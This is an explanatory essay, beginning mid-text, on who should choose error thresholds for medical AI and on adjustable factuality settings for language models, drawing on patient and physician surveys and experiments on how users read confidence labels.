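| A | A probability | The clinician | Reads the image and makes a recommendation to suit the patient |
| B | A recommendation tailored to the patient | The AI | Reads the image and accepts or overturns the recommendation |
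| C | A probability | Nobody | Reads the image and makes a recommendation |
| D | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Nobody | Reads the image and accepts or overturns the recommendation |
| E | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Nobody | Nothing |
| F | A recommendation tailored to the patient | The AI | Nothing |

Birch and colleagues favour pathways A and B. Giving doctors only the probability, as pathway C does, isn't enough, because a doctor who knows nothing about the patient's values has to rely on someone else's. Pathway F respects the patient's values but removes the clinician, which the public seems unwilling to accept. They cite a Dutch study in which people opposed letting AI read mammograms alone, and they found similar resistance in their own survey of American patient-advocacy groups. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions,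 Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) similarly reports that American patients are more comfortable than doctors with AI-driven decisions, provided that humans still oversee them.

To learn what patients value, Birch and colleagues suggest a questionnaire like those financial advisers use to measure an investor's appetite for risk. It would cover false positives, false negatives, overtreatment and the value of extra years of life in better or worse health. For example, patients might say whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. They could set aside their usual preferences on a particular occasion. Patients who have no preferences, or don't want to state them, would get a "sensible default" threshold.

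Many patients might end up with the default setting, so whoever chooses it would still decide how the software handles their cases. Turning patients' answers into a threshold is also difficult. Agreeing with a statement shows which error a patient fears more, but not how much more. *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI about the proposal, suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. Under the threshold formula, 90% means that a needless follow-up is nine times as bad as a missed disease. Few people who dislike hospitals would weigh the two errors that way, particularly if the follow-up were only a biopsy.

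### What Swedish doctors and the public would accept

In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) asked what error rates people would tolerate. In 2025 they mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. It described three tasks (assessing chest pain, assessing a sore throat, and detecting a heart attack on an electrocardiogram) and how well humans do them. Respondents then gave the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer needlessly. The table shows the results for chest pain.

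| | Nurse's performance | Physicians' minimum for AI | Public's minimum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, of 100 real emergencies | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Referred, of 100 patients who don't need it | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups wanted AI to outperform the nurse on both measures, and the pattern was similar for the other tasks. Physicians would tolerate five missed emergencies in 100, while the public would tolerate none. Only referring everyone would guarantee that no emergency is missed, but that would exceed the public's own limit on needless referrals. Rasmus Arvidsson likewise says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI that labeled every patient sick would miss no serious illness but would be useless.

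The survey supports Birch and colleagues' view that doctors' preferences can differ from patients'. But it doesn't provide a threshold, because respondents could demand fewer misses and fewer needless referrals at the same time. To set a threshold, researchers would need to know how many more needless referrals people would accept for each extra emergency found. A survey could ask about this by offering a choice between two points on one system's ROC curve. The response rates, 45% for physicians and 31% for the public, also leave some doubt about how representative the answers are.

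High expectations also exist outside Sweden. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of Australian dermatologists said that AI should make no more errors than the best dermatologist. Developers can use standards like this as a goal for improving a model, but not to decide where to set its threshold.

### Objections to personal thresholds

People's stated values can shift with the wording of a question. In the "standard gamble", for instance, researchers ask a patient to choose between living with an illness and taking a treatment that would either restore full health or kill them. They vary the chance of death until the patient has no preference. A patient who has no preference at a 10% chance of death values life with the illness at 0.9, on a scale where full health is 1. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human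 Values*, warn that answers to such questions are sensitive to framing and context. A patient might answer differently if the question mentioned a 90% chance of survival instead of a 10% chance of death.

But a developer or doctor who chooses one threshold for everyone can be inconsistent too. Physicians at Cleveland Clinic said they would treat at a clot risk more than four times the threshold implied by their prescribing. A patient's unstable answer also does not always change their care. If new wording changes a patient's ratio of harms from 19 to nine, the threshold moves from 5% to 10%, and the recommendation changes only if the patient's probability is between those values. A clinician could ask again in those cases and otherwise accept the first answer.

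Patients may also misunderstand what a lower threshold can achieve. Many don't know about overdiagnosis, which means finding a real disease that would never have caused harm. An overdiagnosed cancer isn't a false positive, so a questionnaire about false alarms could miss the problem. Finding a harmful disease earlier doesn't always help either. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, describes a trial in which doctors started chemotherapy earlier when a blood test suggested that ovarian cancer had returned, but the patients lived no longer. Someone who chose a low threshold in that situation would be relying on a benefit the trial didn't find. Patients can say how much they would value a longer life, but they need doctors to tell them whether earlier treatment is likely to provide it.

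The strongest objection to letting patients choose the threshold is that their choices can harm other people. At the first invented clinic in the opening section, the lower threshold flags 365 of 1,000 patients and the higher one flags 170. If three in ten patients chose the lower threshold, and were no more likely than the others to be ill, they would take up nearly half of the follow-up appointments. A patient who chose a high threshold for tuberculosis could infect other people. Birch and colleagues' argument from autonomy is strongest when errors mainly affect the person choosing, as in decisions about how extensive an operation should be. When errors affect others, the health service has a good reason to limit the range of choices, though not necessarily to allow only one.

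Several people may claim a say in a decision about even one patient. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is short but healthy, with a growth hormone level near the bottom of the normal range. He might want daily injections for a possible gain of two centimetres, while his doctor worries about rare side effects and his insurer about the cost. Yu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider the case as the doctor, the insurer and the parents, to show how easily users can steer a model towards different values. An adjustable setting would therefore need a rule about who may adjust it, since a hospital or insurer could otherwise use it to save money.

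Another objection is that researchers have often tested the software at only one threshold. But a company can test several and publish the error rates for each, as Annalise did for its chest X-ray software. Patients could then choose among the tested settings, or a doctor could choose for them after a conversation. A harder problem is that the probability itself may be unreliable for an individual. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) uses ovarian tumours to show that individual estimates vary widely depending on how researchers build the model and which population they study, and that larger datasets alone won't fix this. If one reasonable model gives a woman a 20% risk and another gives her 4%, the choice of model could matter as much as her values.

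This problem affects fixed thresholds too, but it weakens pathway B in particular, because a tailored recommendation looks more precise than it is. Birch and colleagues suggest showing a range of probabilities when the data are poor, which is easier in pathway A, where a doctor can explain the range. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* adds that building values into software could lead doctors to think they no longer need to weigh false positives and false negatives themselves.

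Legal responsibility is also unsettled. Yu and colleagues note that doctors who respect a patient's values may have to override an AI's recommendation, and that legal scholars are still working out the consequences for liability. If a patient chose a high threshold and the software then missed a cancer, the vendor might blame the patient's choice, and the patient might say that nobody had explained the choice. A record of the conversation would help, but it wouldn't settle who was responsible, and it shouldn't be used to pass all the blame to the patient. When Ploug and colleagues (2021) studied what the Danish public wanted from medical AI, the most important factor was that physicians remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment.

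The proposal is therefore most convincing for decisions that aren't urgent and mainly affect the patient, such as ovarian surgery or long-term use of statins. It is much less suitable for a sepsis alert, where the patient may be too ill to answer questions and each false alarm takes up a nurse's time.

### Acting on a risk and stating a claim

Setting a threshold for ordering a biopsy means deciding when to act, by weighing the harm of a missed disease against the harm of a needless procedure. People value these harms differently. A factuality level is instead a threshold for stating something as true, and it determines how many false statements a reader must accept in exchange for more content. Birch and colleagues' argument applies to language models only if people can reasonably want different thresholds for this too.

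The best argument for letting clinicians or patients control the setting is that the same answer has different uses. Gong and colleagues say that answers should be cautious in medicine and law, while some errors are acceptable in brainstorming. But some medical work resembles brainstorming. Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, surveyed 357 physicians around the start of 2024 and found that some used unauthorised chatbots for a second opinion on rare cases and on lists of possible diagnoses. A specialist with a puzzling patient may want ten suggestions even if nine are wrong, because one could lead to the diagnosis and tests can rule out the others.

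Humpherys and Jones (2026) use an invented example in *Accuracy Is Not Risk* to show what a strict threshold could hide. A patient arrives at an emergency department with chest discomfort, and an AI estimates the probability of each of five possible causes.

| Cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days if this is the cause | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
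| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 20 |

A model set to list only causes with a probability above 50% would list only reflux, which carries a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest. The patient's overall risk is about 5.6%, more than 50 times as high. With a 90% threshold, the model would list no cause. An aortic tear is the least likely cause but accounts for more than a third of the expected deaths and cardiac arrests.

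Someone at home with the same pain is deciding whether to seek care. They may not need all five names, and a long list could confuse them, but they need to know that the risk is high enough to go to hospital. That advice depends on a threshold for acting, so people's values matter in the way Birch and colleagues describe.

The best argument against adjustable factuality is that a model can mention a possibility without asserting it, whereas a doctor must either order a biopsy or not. In the same example, "this patient has a torn aorta" is probably false, but "there is about a 4% chance of a torn aorta" can be true. A model with sound probabilities can therefore give a specialist all five possibilities without stating anything false. On this view, purpose should determine which possibilities a model mentions and how much detail it gives, but nobody needs it to present more falsehoods as facts.

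False statements can also reach people who never chose the setting. A specialist might ask for speculative suggestions and paste one into the patient's record, where another doctor or an insurer reads it as a diagnosis. Humpherys and Jones describe a similar danger when software passes on only its most likely label, because staff and insurers may then treat an uncertain label as established.

The argument against a lower threshold is stronger for claims that a model can restate as probabilities than for claims such as "doctors have reported this rash with this drug". Calling the second kind of claim uncertain doesn't make it true, but a specialist may still want to see it, because looking it up takes a few minutes and a correct lead could be valuable. Most patients would find it much harder to check. So there is a case for a lower threshold when the reader can check the claim and is likely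 to do so. Being a clinician isn't enough. In Kenya, clinical officers using the first version of AI Consult at least partly followed more than half of its potentially harmful recommendations.

### Whether people can judge a model's reliability

Adjustable factuality would also require users to understand what the setting means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used chatbots at least weekly. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, and others the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

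Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. For health advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, and 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge its accuracy. In a separate experiment, 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The medical question was about the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, and the wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

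| Average rating of accuracy, from 1 to 5 | |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.78 |
| Wrong answers | 3.63 |
| Answers marked high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked low confidence | 3.62 |

Labeling an answer as high-confidence raised its rating about as much as being correct did. People rated medical answers slightly lower than the others, but the pattern was the same. Participants saw only a screenshot and couldn't look anything up, so they might do better in everyday use. Still, the result suggests that a misleading confidence label could easily cancel out people's limited ability to judge an answer from its text.

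In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 American graduates without medical jobs to answer eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could check its answers by following links or searching the web. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or each word.

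| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | No clear change | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | No clear change | 65% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Showing uncertainty for each word made them agree with the AI more often, and showing it for each reasoning step made them check less. The group with word-level uncertainty could also use a slider to set how uncertain a word had to be before the software highlighted it. This is the closest any of these experiments came to giving users control, but the slider changed only the highlighting, not the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the model was often overconfident even when wrong, so a better measure of uncertainty might have helped more.

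Earlier studies also have mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved users' accuracy, trust and satisfaction. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers but didn't make their judgments more accurate. Both results make sense if expressing uncertainty helps only when it coincides with errors. A model that hedges everything makes people doubt its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Links to sources have a similar limitation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that links can help people spot errors, but that citations can also increase trust when the sources barely support the claim.

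An accurate display may not be the best one for learning. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then worked without it. Some saw probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy, some saw less certain ones, and others saw only its verdicts. Only the group that saw the less certain probabilities became better calibrated, and its calibration error fell by about a third. That group didn't become clearly better than the others at recognising cancerous cells. A training tool might therefore benefit from cautious probabilities, but a doctor using the same display to decide on treatment would get a distorted estimate of the risk.

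### Four designs compared

A vendor or hospital could combine several of these designs, but they divide the choice differently.

| Design | Who chooses | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | Vendor, within any limits a regulator sets | The tested error rates apply to the product in use | Everyone gets the same balance of errors |
| Clinician's control above a fixed minimum | Clinician or hospital | The setting can suit the patient and the task | Clinicians might use it to reduce their own work |
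| Patient's control | Patient | The setting can reflect the patient's values | Patients may misunderstand it, and others may bear the costs |
| Confidence shown claim by claim | The reader decides what to trust | The answer keeps its uncertain content | Readers may not use the information well |

A fixed setting makes sense when nobody checks the result before it affects the patient. A language model's developer could fix a high level of reliability for drug doses, where a confident error could be fatal. But an official tool that is too cautious may drive doctors to other tools. The Swedish physicians who used unauthorised chatbots told Petersson and Holmén that the chatbots made up for gaps in their hospitals' own systems.

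Clinicians could be allowed to choose the setting within limits. For example, if a regulator required a sensitivity of at least 90%, a hospital with the 2025 version of Annalise's software could use either of the two lower thresholds for spinal fractures but not the highest. A minimum sensitivity wouldn't limit false alarms, and the regulator would still have to justify the figure. The hospital should also record when clinicians override the software. According to *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a pattern of overrides may reveal patients' preferences or a fault in the model.

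Some people doubt that clinicians should control the setting at all. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in a September 2026 paper that AI working alone will probably provide better care than a doctor working with AI, at least for work that depends mainly on thinking. The head of the American Medical Association replied that some of their evidence came from simulations, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if Emanuel and Khosla are right about accuracy, someone still has to ask the patient how many needless operations are worth risking to avoid a missed cancer, because a better diagnosis doesn't settle that.

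Patients who controlled a language model's factuality level directly might understandably choose the strictest setting because it looks safest, but it could be the most dangerous. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that "if it were my health", high confidence wouldn't be enough and the figure should be 100%. With the filters that researchers have tested, very strict settings often delete most of the answer. In the invented ibuprofen example, a patient who asked for 99% reliability would receive no warning about kidney damage. It would make more sense to let patients choose how much detail they want, or whether to see unlikely but serious causes of their symptoms, while the vendor keeps essential warnings in every answer.

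Showing a confidence level for each claim would avoid deleting those warnings, but a percentage for the leading diagnosis can distract readers from how dangerous the alternative is. Humpherys and Jones give an example of two patients with the same leading diagnosis, at 70% confidence. The remaining 30% is for a fairly harmless condition in the first patient, whose overall risk is 1.3%, and for a very dangerous one in the second, whose overall risk is 27.7%.

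A chatbot could instead separate facts it is sure of from possibilities worth checking, and say what to do about each serious possibility. Users might not welcome this. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that people tend to prefer answers that sound certain, and that training on their preferences can teach models to avoid hedging. If users could choose the tone as well as the level of detail, many might turn off the hedging that shows them when to check.
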